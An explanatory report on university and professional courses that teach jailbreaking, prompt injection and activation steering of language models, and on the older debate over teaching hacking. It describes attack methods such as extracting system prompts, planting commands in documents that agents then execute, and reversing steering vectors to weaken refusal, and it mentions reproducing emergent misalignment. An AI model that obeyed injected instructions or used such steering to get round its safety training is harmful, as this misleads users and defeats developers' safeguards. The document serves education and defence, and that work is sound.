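# Teaching jailbreaking and model steering in universities: misuse risks and safeguards

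## What jailbreaking and model steering are, and why teaching them is disputed

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives an output its developer trained it to refuse. Model steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers use both to find and study weaknesses in AI systems. Some university courses now have students practise them, and people disagree about whether that is wise. Critics worry that some students who learn to break safeguards will use the skill to do harm. Supporters reply that nobody can defend a system without knowing how people attack it. Universities had much the same dispute in 2003 over a course in writing computer viruses.

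### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, and it picks up whatever that text contains, including dangerous material. A second round of training shapes how it responds. In the most common method, human annotators rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step called adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and then train it to handle them properly. As a result, the model declines requests that its developer considers harmful, a behaviour called refusal.

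Safety training seems to hide dangerous knowledge more than remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites work arguing that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A jailbreak is a way past the wrapper. Jailbreaking is still possible, though developers have made it harder, partly by adding filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues observed that many leading models resisted most well-known jailbreaking methods, but that people kept finding new ones.

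### A chatbot with a secret word

The security company Lakera runs an online game called Gandalf that demonstrates jailbreaking without any dangerous content. The chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message, contains a password and an order not to reveal it. The player tries to get the chatbot to reveal the password. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), which used the game to test automated attackers, describes extra defences that inspect the player's message and the chatbot's reply, so a winning message has to get past those as well as the model's own training. The game can score each attempt by whether the password was revealed, without anyone judging the player's intentions. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks from players in *Gandalf the Red*.

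Pfister and colleagues explain that such attacks work because a language model receives both the developer's commands and other people's text as words, with no strict separation between them. They also split an attack into two parts. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to do, and the trigger is the technique that makes the model more likely to do it. This split matters for teaching because an exercise can make the payload harmless without changing the trigger. It does this with a stand-in target, a harmless forbidden output, such as a password, that replaces dangerous content. A student who wins the game therefore leaves with no dangerous text, but has practised a technique that may or may not work on a request the model resists more strongly.

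The same game also shows that defences can make a product less useful. A developer could stop every attack by blocking every message, but the product would then be useless. Pfister and colleagues found that defences written into the system prompt can also make answers to ordinary users worse, even when they block nobody.

Some writers use the term prompt injection for any attack made through the text a model receives. Others reserve it for indirect injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on a user's behalf. The narrower use is helpful because it distinguishes these attacks, which an outsider makes against the user, from jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's rules.

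### Permission and access

Red teaming is authorised testing of a system by people who act as its attackers. It resembles the older practice of penetration testing, in which experts simulate attacks on a computer network with permission. A red teamer and a criminal may send a model the same message, but they differ in whether the owner agreed to it and in what they do with the result. Developers depend on red teamers because they need specific examples of failures before they can train a model against them. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

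A student's options also depend on the kind of model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service and under the provider's terms, and the provider can monitor traffic, fix faults and close accounts. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer. Its developer cannot see what users do with it or recall copies, and users can remove its safeguards much more easily. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which hosted services do not normally give, so in practice classes on steering use open-weight models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability.

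### Steering, step by step

A language model turns each word fragment in a passage into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers rather than replacing them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this running total, known as the residual stream, to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers at any one point are the model's activations. Because the layers work by addition, someone with access to the model can add their own numbers too.

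Suppose a student wants a model to write more cheerfully. The student collects two sets of short texts that differ in mood and in as little else as possible, such as warm and sour reviews of the same restaurants. The model processes both sets while the student's code records the activations at one chosen layer. The code then averages the activations for each set and subtracts the sour average from the warm one. The result is a steering vector, v: a list of numbers that points, roughly, from sour towards warm. While the model writes, the code adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

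h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation the model computed, a is the strength of the push, and h' is the activation the next layer receives. The model's parameters do not change, and setting a to zero restores its usual behaviour.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the warm texts average (3, 1) and the sour ones (1, 2). Then v = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). If the model is at h = (1, 1) and a = 0.5, then h' = (1 + 0.5 × 2, 1 − 0.5 × 1) = (2, 0.5). We can measure warmth by multiplying each entry of an activation by the matching entry of v and adding the products. The warm average scores 5 and the sour average 0, and steering raises the model's score from 1 to 3.5.

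| Strength a | Steered activation h' | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| 2 | (5, −1) | 11 |

A real model has far more numbers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) used a model with 4,096 at each position and a more elaborate way of building the vector. Morise asked the model for a question about a topic without specifying the type, and used steering alone to choose among seven types, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. For four of the seven, more than 90 per cent of the outputs were of the intended type at the best setting. Stronger steering made the questions less fluent.

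### What limits steering

The last row of the table shows why. At a = 2 the activation lies well beyond anything either set of reviews produced, so the later layers have to process numbers unlike those from training. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses vectors built by subtracting averages and shows mathematically that, past a certain strength, the model's predictions concentrate on a few words or its output stops depending on the prompt. No single strength is safe for every input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a strength that suits one input often works badly for another.

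A second difficulty is choosing the layer, because Agrawal (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, finds that the best one often differs between behaviours and between models, so experimenters have to repeat the search each time. This obstacle may not last, as Agrawal also offers a shortcut that typically recovered 97 per cent of the best possible gain on multiple-choice tests from only three candidate layers.

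Other problems with steering seem harder to fix. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated well-known steering demonstrations by the AI company Anthropic on an open-weight model. They reproduced the basic effect but found it fragile, because results depended on layer, strength and context. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews research reporting that, on some inputs, a steering vector can even shift the model's behavior in the opposite direction to the one intended.

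*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and ordinary retraining, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects, such as worse fluency or weaker reasoning. No steering method beat a well-written prompt at producing the desired concept without also doing more damage elsewhere, so prompting is probably the better choice for something like a cheerful tone. This finding applies to concepts that a model will express on request, and does not show how steering compares with prompting when the model would refuse.

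*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors can partly overlap with a model's internal direction for refusal, in which case steering also changes how often jailbreaks succeed. A classroom exercise on an apparently unrelated trait could therefore make a student's model refuse less reliably, even if no one intended it.

### Why both skills are dual use

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both protection and harm. Steering is dual-use because changing the sign of the strength a reverses the direction in which a vector pushes the model. In the experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a sets both the "strength and sign of the push". The first row of the table uses the same vector as the third but moves the model towards sourness.

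Barez and colleagues give a less trivial example, a medical chatbot that abandons sound advice when the patient objects. Adding a vector that points from giving in towards holding firm makes the chatbot steadier, and subtracting it should make the chatbot give in sooner. Safety researchers also build vectors for refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) surveys several methods that strengthen refusal of harmful requests and leave ordinary ones alone, and the same arithmetic can be reversed to weaken refusal. Barez and colleagues conclude that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they can suppress it. This may be an overstatement, because layer, strength and context constrain attackers as well as defenders, and a reversed vector may produce nonsense. But no version of the technique works only for good purposes, so a course that teaches students to suppress harmful behaviour also teaches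 them how to induce it.

Jailbreaking is also dual-use, for a simpler reason. To repair a model, a developer needs the same attack that a misuser could use to exploit it, at least until the repair is made. Barez and colleagues argue that the dual-use problem calls for care over what researchers publish but does not justify restricting the research. It is less clear whether that reasoning extends to teaching, because a course gives students practice and feedback, which a published paper does not.

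### Two claims that evidence could test

Official bodies already expect some teaching of this kind. Apostol Vassilev, presenting the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI, listed helping universities develop curricula among its benefits. According to the OECD's summary, the catalogue covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the misuse of generative models. This is not evidence that such courses do good. The dispute is easier to examine as two claims about what happens to students.

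Critics claim that these courses increase misuse. The relevant measure is added misuse, which is the harm students cause after a course minus the harm they would have caused without it. A graduate who jailbreaks a model for a criminal purpose counts against the course only to the extent that they would not have tried or succeeded otherwise. Policy analysts judge the release of open-weight models in a similar way, by how much risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. An ideal test would compare the later conduct of students who took the course with that of similar applicants who did not get a place.

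Supporters claim that the course produces better defenders. A fair test would compare it with another course, since almost any teaching is better than none. In offensive exercises, students attack a system instead of configuring or defending one. If these exercises are worth the risk, students who did them should later find more faults or build stronger defences than equally able students who spent the same hours on defence alone.

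Both claims can be true at once, because the first is about rare individuals and the second is about the typical graduate. One determined misuser among several hundred graduates might do most of the damage. Good average results on a skills test therefore cannot rule out added misuse, and a single criminal case cannot show that the other students learned nothing useful.

Whether the benefits of teaching these techniques outweigh the risks depends partly on the safeguards. Screening applicants limits who learns the techniques, while containment uses physical, technical and procedural measures to keep an exercise and its products inside the class. Some of these measures may also make the course less useful. For example, a student who has only extracted passwords from a game may be less ready for a real attack on a hospital's chatbot.

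## What students do in these courses

Jailbreaking and steering usually take up a lecture, a lab or a couple of weeks in a larger course on security, AI safety or interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally. Jailbreaking is already taught to beginners. UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 360* (2026), an introduction to security, lists it alongside ciphers and web security. The risk is hard to judge from the topic alone because the exercises vary. Students may extract a fake secret from a toy chatbot in one class and attack a system in daily use in another, and only some classes have them work on a fix.

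### A two-week graduate module

In a January 2026 article in the Journal of Cybersecurity Education Research and Practice, Dominic A. Wilson described a pilot module for 16 graduate cybersecurity students. For two weeks the students acted as a red team against a custom platform that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question. Many company chatbots work this way. The platform ran open-source models locally, so the students' attacks did not go to an outside provider.

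Wilson wanted to cover attacks that security curricula often leave out, so the students' attacks included prompt injection, jailbreaking and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer information about its training data. Afterwards the students averaged 88 per cent on a quiz, and 90 per cent reported more confidence. Ninety per cent of 16 students is 14.4, so Wilson either rounded the confidence figure or did not have an answer from everyone.

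The module had no comparison group, and Wilson presents it as an exploratory case study. Judging by the quiz average, students could answer most of the questions by the end, but we do not know how many they could have answered at the start, or after two weeks of lectures on the same attacks. The hands-on work would have added little if a lecture class had averaged 85 per cent, but an average of 60 would make the case for it much stronger. Confidence is harder to interpret, because students can become surer of a skill without getting better at it. An employer also cannot tell from a quiz whether a graduate would find a fault in an unfamiliar product.

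### Attacking an application

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a longer course at Portland State University. Students first compare language models, then build applications around them. They then attack vulnerable applications similar to the ones they built, and finally use models for security work.

One exercise uses an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, to answer plain-English questions about a database. A user can ask it to look up a password hash, the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, or to delete the table of users, and it will do either. Students then work with a second agent that can run only one kind of lookup and accepts only usernames made of letters and digits. Ordinary code outside the model enforces both restrictions, so they should hold even when an attacker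 has successfully manipulated the model.

A later exercise demonstrates indirect injection. Students receive an agent that can read documents and run commands on a computer. One of the documents, about the Pokémon character Bulbasaur, contains a planted command, which the agent runs when a user asks what Bulbasaur can do. In the published example the command only fetches the university's home page, but students can see that an attacker could have planted something worse. Students also practise jailbreaking and extracting hidden system prompts, in exercises written for the course.

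The last part of the course may pose a greater misuse risk than the jailbreaks. Students test whether models can find, exploit and fix flaws in code, and they also study social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Feng and Baker-Robinson chose tasks with known answers, many from practice competitions, so that students could check the model's work. The targets are therefore not new, but students could later use the same methods on real code.

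George Washington University's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026) adapts a lab from one of the university's courses for teachers at other institutions, who run it themselves and then design their own versions. Participants attack a deliberately vulnerable study and quiz assistant. Its documents contain obviously fake markers called canaries, and a participant proves a leak by getting the assistant to output one. In other tasks, participants try to bypass the assistant's guardrails and exploit its document retrieval.

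These guardrails are written instructions placed around the model, which GWU runs from a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1. A participant who gets past them has bypassed the application's rules, not the model's safety training. In this respect, the lab is more like the password game than an attempt to get dangerous advice from a commercial chatbot.

### Attacking the model itself

At Princeton University (2026), pairs of students in a security course try to make a small open-weight model output a forbidden text, a nonsense code with a message saying the course is fun. The staff invented the text, so the model's developer cannot have trained the model to refuse it, and the ban presumably comes from the exercise.

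Students begin by writing prompts by hand. They then run an automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for a prompt that works. Finally, they build such an attack on a smaller model and try it on the first, as an attacker might if they couldn't see inside the target. Staff supply most of the code and do not expect students to have machine learning experience. Students fill in the gaps, vary the settings and answer reflection questions, then hand in their notebooks (documents that mix code and text). They learn to run and understand known attacks, but get less practice at inventing new ones.

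In the jailbreaking session of UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), students tried to jailbreak a more realistic target, the university's own AI assistant, TritonGPT. Testing a live system raises questions of permission that testing a downloaded model does not, though a university can probably settle these more easily for its own assistant than for a company's product.

In Stanford University's *Equity and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), groups red-team AI models by hand and run automated tests, using methods like those that policy proposals would require developers to use. They present their hypotheses, methods and results orally, and consider what such tests can reveal and whether they are practical. A group that finds no faults can presumably still do well, because the test itself may be poor.

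### Steering exercises

Steering exercises require more measurement. In Neural Mechanics, a course at Northeastern University (2026), computer science students and doctoral students from other fields work in teams to study how language models represent a concept from one of those fields. Each team aims to write a publishable paper. The course covers steering in the second week of teaching, with a class exercise about humour.

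In Northeastern University's *Week 2*, students search Neuronpedia, a public database of directions in models' activations that seem to match particular concepts. They choose a direction related to jokes and add it to a model's activations while asking the model ordinary questions, such as what a banana is. They try four positive strengths, from 0.5 to 5, and then a negative one to see whether the answers become less funny. The model runs on NDIF, a remote research service that lets users alter the internals of open-weight models without owning the necessary hardware.

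For the project that follows, each team picks a concept and writes 10 to 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept. The team computes vectors from early, middle and late layers and tests them on at least five examples, each with an unsteered output, one with the concept amplified and one with it suppressed. Students also report side effects and explain how they would judge whether steering had succeeded. In Princeton's exercise, the staff have already set the test for success, which is whether the forbidden code appears.

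Stanford's course on interpretability uses similarly mild examples. Its lecture slides, titled *interventions*, start from a model that associates nurses with "she" and doctors with "he", and students write code to remove this gender association from the activations. The *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* gives three quarters of the grade to a final project. Students recreate a key figure from a published paper and explain it well enough for a classmate to follow. This is useful training for researchers because many steering results are fragile and need to be checked.

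In one narrow respect, a steering exercise may be more useful to a misuser than a jailbreak exercise with a harmless target, even though its mild topic makes it look safer. The code for steering does not depend on the concept, and Northeastern University introduces contrasting prompts with an example about refusing to explain how to bake cookies. A student who can steer humour in an open-weight model has learned much of what they would need to steer a harmful concept, though finding a layer and strength that work could still be difficult. However, a prompt that makes a tiny model print a nonsense code may well fail on a hosted model with stronger training and filters.

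A single exercise can also cover both subjects. Anderson's (2025) slides for *CS 333*, a language-processing course at Wellesley College, describe a class demonstration that jailbroke a model to show students how fragile safety training is. It used interpretability methods, including activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with other values. A university that reviewed only courses with "jailbreaking" or "hacking" in the title would miss this course.

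### What follows the attack

Few of these exercises require students to repair the system they attacked. Portland State comes closest, because its students see the weak database agent and then work with a version that blocks the same attacks. Princeton University's assignment also includes a defence task, but the task is to protect an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. The half of the assignment on language models consists of three kinds of attack.

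Students in the George Washington University lab write about defences but do not build them. Of the 100 points, 60 are for testing the three kinds of attack, 25 for analysing the root cause and reasoning about defences, and 15 for documentation, honest evidence and disclosure of any help from AI. The companion notes, *Securing AI Systems*, cover five layers of defence, including filters on what users type and limits on what the application can do.

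In *Lecture 8 Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection* at UC San Diego, Wang (2025) opened a discussion of defences by asking students for their own ideas, then asked whether a defence for images from the previous lecture could work for text. That defence adds random noise to a picture many times and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. Students had to work out what would count as noise in a sentence and how to take a vote among text answers. The slides then introduced SmoothLLM, a published method that applies the idea to language models.

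Discussion of this kind takes less time than building a defence, but it is harder to check. A teacher can test a built defence by repeating the attack that worked before and checking whether ordinary users still get good answers. A written proposal can sound sensible even if the defence it describes would fail both tests.

### How the wording of an assignment affects the attacks

Students will probably look for the faults named in their assignment. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much instructions matter, using AI agents as the attackers. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and the expertise expected of testers. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others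 named a particular risk and defined each type of harm within it.

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each one for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The least detailed version named only the area, the next named a type of harm within it, and the most detailed added one specific harm. The same attacking model, using the same method throughout, produced 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried these on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

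The broadest and the most specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The same patterns appeared when the researchers repeated the work with a frontier model as both attacker and target.

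The finding on specificity is the firmest because the researchers deliberately varied specificity. Length, examples and definitions differed only as they already did among the five original texts, so some other difference between those texts could explain the results. Students might also respond differently from the AI agents. They can ask the teacher what a vague assignment means, and they may simply copy a worked example. Copying would raise the number of successful attacks without much learning, so teachers should not choose the wording that produces the most successes.

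The instructions for an exercise limit what students can find. An assignment about leaking planted markers will mostly turn up leaks. If no student reports dangerous medical advice, that may be only because nobody asked for any. Feffer and colleagues also observe that human testers are often told what they must not do, while AI agents are often told that ethical limits do not apply. Teachers who borrow prompts from automated red teaming should therefore check them for such instructions.

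### Who gets a place

Places can be hard to get, at least in specialist courses. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, an account by the course's head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the class. Around half were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students. Staff chose students based on their interest, background and a preliminary homework assignment.

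The homework asked applicants to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Applicants therefore had to produce a misbehaving model before they were admitted. This is a sensible test of ability and commitment, but a capable applicant who intended to misuse the skill could also pass it.

Stanford received more than 200 applications for its interpretability course and said that staff, mentors and computing power limited the number of places (Stanford University, 2026). Northeastern requires linear algebra, probability and experience with deep learning. Princeton's course is open to students with much less background, but its listed aims include learning to "use your powers ethically".

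One of the topics students liked best in Harvard's course was persona vectors, which steer a model's character traits. The course encouraged students to make their work public. Final projects went on the course website, and students published 11 posts on the forum LessWrong. The teaching assistant thought this would help students find work in AI safety. Publishing the work makes the results easier to check, but it also meant that people outside the course could read about the techniques, even though places were limited.

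### Training for working professionals

Companies now sell similar training to people who already work in security. On 30 September, *Introducing Adversary Intelligence* (Schroeder, 2026) announced a course from the security company SpecterOps that teaches people to build, evaluate, attack and defend language models and agents. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was a partner in the launch. The course has eight hours of material, with practical labs. It covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Participants get 30 days of access to the course and a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

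OpenAI's involvement suggests that at least one leading developer considers practicing attacks on models a normal part of security work. But both companies have a commercial interest, since SpecterOps sells training and OpenAI gains users for its products.

Universities also need these skills for their own systems. In May 2026, the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE offered university security staff *Applied AI Security for Higher Ed Professionals*, four 90-minute sessions in which they attacked language models in a controlled practice environment. EDUCAUSE said that universities were rapidly adopting AI systems that handle sensitive student data, and that most of their security teams had never tested such systems for weaknesses.

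## What happened when universities taught hacking

AI courses like these are too new for anyone to know what most of their graduates will do. Courses in attacking ordinary computers and networks have been debated for two decades, and there is a small amount of data on how their students behaved.

### Calgary's virus-writing course

In May 2003, the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware, in which fourth-year computer science students would write viruses, which copy themselves into other programs; worms, which spread across networks on their own; and Trojan horses, which are malicious programs that pose as useful ones. Fisher (2003), in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class*, thought it might be the first such course anywhere. IT World Canada reported an expected enrolment of sixteen.

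Two closely linked groups of anti-virus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, condemned the plan in a joint statement. eWeek reported that their members were mainly people who protected large numbers of users, along with some employees of anti-virus companies. The groups thought nobody needed to write new viruses to understand or prevent them, because the internet already held plenty to take apart. Robert Vibert, who spoke for both groups, told ITBusiness.ca that the approach had "no advantage" and many disadvantages. Sophos and Trend Micro were among several companies that would not hire anyone who had taken the class, according to *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003).

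Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) reported that the professor, John Aycock, believed computer professionals needed to be able to write a virus in order to stop viruses. Graham Cluley of Sophos disagreed, saying in Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003) that none of the Sophos employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a virus.

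Both could be right, because an analyst who can take a virus apart and follow every step could probably write one, even without having done so. Cluley's staff show that people can become experts without writing viruses, but not whether writing one would have taught them faster. Neither side offered the comparison of teaching methods needed to answer that.

The anti-virus groups suggested that students instead write safe programs that demonstrate how a virus gets into a computer, without the code that makes it reproduce. Stand-in targets in AI exercises follow the same principle but remove a different danger. An escaped virus can spread without anyone's help, whereas an ordinary jailbreak prompt spreads only if people pass it on. Accidents are therefore a smaller worry in a jailbreaking course than they were at Calgary, and students' later choices matter relatively more.

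### The medical analogy

According to *Virus Writing 101* (2011), Calgary defended the course by comparing its approach to medical researchers' work against viruses such as SARS, the respiratory disease then causing an epidemic. Opponents replied that these researchers study a virus's structure or the body's response to it but do not create new viruses. The joint statement, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, made the same point about doctors.

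This reply was too sweeping, because virologists do sometimes alter viruses in secure laboratories. It may also have misdescribed the course, since Ken Barker, the head of computer science, said that students would recode existing viruses rather than create new ones. But that is only slightly reassuring, because an altered virus can get past software that recognises only the original.

The analogy does not help the university's case much either. Most doctors learn to treat infections without altering a virus, and the few scientists who do such work have usually trained for years. The comparison supports letting some specialists handle dangerous material in a secure place more than it supports making this part of an undergraduate degree.

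Dan Seneker, the university's community relations coordinator, had a better argument. Seneker told Gaudin that Harvard teaches nuclear physics and nothing stops a student from misusing that. Seneker also doubted that anyone would spend $40,000 on a degree and wait for this one course in order to become a criminal. This is a good reason to think few criminals would enrol, but it does not cover students who arrive with no bad intentions and get curious after the lesson. The later evidence of misuse mostly concerns students like these.

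### What followed at Calgary

Calgary refused to drop the course. A biographical note in Aycock and Barker's *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* says Aycock "conceived and taught" the university's "infamous" course. In February 2005, Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* reported that the university would add spam and spyware to its teaching. Aycock explained that students would first create such programs and then write the software to fight them. Most of today's AI exercises lack this second step. Calgary's students also had to sign a legal document and work under security cameras.

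In 2003, Virus Bulletin scornfully told the industry to brace itself for a future led by virus writers. Its 2005 report mentions no escaped virus and no graduate in trouble with the police. A hostile trade magazine would probably have mentioned either, so the course had probably caused no known incident by then.

That is reassuring about accidents, but the class was too small to show much about students' later conduct. Even if one graduate in fifty went on to do serious harm, which would be an alarming rate, a class of sixteen would contain no such person about 72 per cent of the time (0.98^16). Calgary would have had to teach the course for many years and keep track of its graduates before a clean record meant much.

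### Whether to trust students

In *Is it Safe?* (2004), Logan and Clarkson pointed out that using the tools of a security course may break the university's own network rules. The computer science department may want students to practise with software that the computing service is trying to keep out. They concluded that departments must answer to the rest of the university for what they teach.

In *Teaching students to hack* (2005), Logan and Clarkson warned that if students learn to attack systems without learning the law and ethics involved, a course risks training hackers and security professionals "side-by-side". Other educators still quote the warning, as Hartley does in *Ethical Hacking Pedagogy* (2015). Logan and Clarkson did not oppose attack exercises, and Hartley also cites their view that hands-on training is sometimes more effective than books and lectures. Their warning rests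 on the assumption that teaching ethics changes what students do.

George Ledin, who taught a malware course at Sonoma State University in California, argued in 2011 that universities did growing harm by not teaching malware. This is a fair challenge to critics of courses like Calgary's, who tend to count only the harm from teaching. If graduates who have never seen malware go on to run hospital or bank networks, attackers benefit. But how much harm this does depends on whether graduates can pick up the skills at work, as Cluley's staff apparently did, and on whether the university teaches anything useful.

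A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Teaching Viruses and Worms* in June 2007 recalled taking an advanced security class about two years earlier with a well-known academic, who presented the threats of 1999 as if they were just emerging. Such a course would add little to either misuse or defence, because defenders have had years to respond to old attacks. The problem is worse for AI courses because developers keep training models against known jailbreaks.

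### The argument from moral development

*Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?* (Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis, 2009) is the most careful attempt to show that students deserve trust. It describes two German courses that went at least as far as Calgary's. At Ruhr University Bochum, students formed small pretend crime syndicates, with roles modelled on real ones, and developed worms for Windows. At RWTH Aachen University, students posed as their own teacher and contacted an unsuspecting person, chosen for being tolerant and having a sense of humour. They passed if the reply showed that the target had believed them, and everyone had to attend a debriefing.

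Gröbert and colleagues concede that students could abuse what they learn, and that if students were likely to interfere with other people's property, that would be a reason not to teach them. But they argue that abuse is unlikely, citing the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. At the fourth stage, which typical adults reach, people obey laws because they see that society could not function otherwise. At the fifth, which Kohlberg thought about a quarter of people reach, they reason from justice and the good of society. Gröbert and colleagues suppose that students are intellectually better off than most people, and infer that most students, with guidance, will soon reach the fifth stage.

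Gröbert and colleagues say that harm will follow only with a certain "(unknown)" probability, then say that their previous discussion makes it legitimate to estimate this probability as "low" or even "very low". That discussion is the argument from Kohlberg, which contains no observations of what students did after a hacking course. The weak point in their justification for the teaching is that it depends on a low probability of harm, which they assumed.

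Kohlberg's stages are also an unreliable way to predict behaviour. They describe how people reason about right and wrong, and a student can reason well about a dilemma in class and still try an attack out of curiosity. The fifth stage doesn't guarantee obedience either, because a student who reasons from justice might decide that it is right to break into a corrupt company's computers.

Even a low probability for each student can add up. Suppose a course takes twenty students a year, and each graduate has a one in 200 chance of committing a serious computer crime because of it. Over ten years the course would teach 200 people, and the chance that at least one of them commits such a crime is about 63 per cent. The university might still judge the course worthwhile, but it would need to weigh that risk against an estimate of the benefit. Gröbert and colleagues say nobody can quantify the risks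 or the benefits, which they think rules out a utilitarian calculation, yet they conclude the benefits are worth the risks.

Their second argument, which does not depend on trusting students, is that attacking systems is the only scientific way to work on security. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, they reason that a successful attack can prove a system insecure, but no test can prove a large real system secure. This is a good reason to have people who can attack systems, including language models. But a university can't use it to decide how many students should learn to do so, or which ones.

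The claim that students who learn to attack are better prepared to defend real systems seemed sound to them, but they said it still lacked "empirical proof".

### Attacks on the university's own network

Two years later, data on misuse began to appear. Zouheir Trabelsi of United Arab Emirates University taught students to carry out network attacks in an isolated laboratory, then looked at what happened on the university's real network.

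Trabelsi (2011), in *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks*, used attacks on the tables that computers keep to match addresses on a local network to particular machines. By putting false entries in these tables, an attacker can cut off another user's connection, which is a denial-of-service attack, or secretly route the user's traffic through the attacker's computer. Each time students practised the attacks in the laboratory, the number of malicious packets that their laptops sent into the university network rose considerably. (Packets are the small units in which networks carry data.)

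*Switch's CAM Table Poisoning Attack* (Trabelsi, 2012) reports the same pattern with a different exercise. Students learned to corrupt the tables that network switches use to decide where to send data, and malicious traffic aimed at the university's switches increased after each lab.

The lab is by far the most likely cause, because the traffic increased every time a class practised an attack and consisted of the attack that the class had just practised. A single rise could have been a coincidence, such as a new worm reaching the campus that week. The logs also don't rely on students telling the truth about themselves, as surveys do.

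But the number of packets is a poor measure of how many students were involved. One student who leaves an attack tool running can send thousands, so the rise could come from most of the class or from two keen students. Some of the traffic may have been accidental, if students reconnected to the campus network without switching the tool off. The counts also don't show whether anyone lost a connection or had a password stolen.

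Trabelsi's anonymous surveys suggest that the behaviour was common. According to Hartley, 88 per cent of students in one survey admitted trying to "sniff" the university network (capture other people's traffic), and 70 per cent said they had tried to hack into faculty members' computers.

*Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), by Trabelsi and Margaret McCoey, reached a similar conclusion from both logs of students' malicious activity and survey answers. It found "potentially a high risk of inappropriate and illegal behavior". Hartley reports that 85 per cent of the students said they had repeated the lab activity outside the isolated network, apparently against web and email servers, and that 89 per cent denied any malicious intent.

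These figures probably should not count as a new survey. *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) reports the same 85 per cent as an earlier paper, *A Hands-on Approach for Teaching Denial of Service Attacks* (Trabelsi and Ibrahim, 2013). Both also report that 86 per cent of students would recommend the exercises. Two separate classes could have produced identical results, but the papers more likely drew on one set of answers. All of this evidence comes from one teacher's research, so it does not show how students behave at other universities.

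### How much misuse the figures show

The 85 per cent figure covers very different acts. A student who tries the attack on a home router with the family's permission has repeated the lab outside the isolated network and done nothing wrong. Attacking the university's email server, however, may disrupt thousands of people, even if the student meant no harm. The students apparently targeted web and email servers, which suggests that many went beyond harmless practice at home.

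Eighty-nine per cent of the students denied malicious intent, so 11 per cent, or about four people in a class of 40, did not. Some of those four may have skipped the question. But if even one of them meant harm, Gröbert and colleagues' estimate of "very low" risk looks doubtful for this group.

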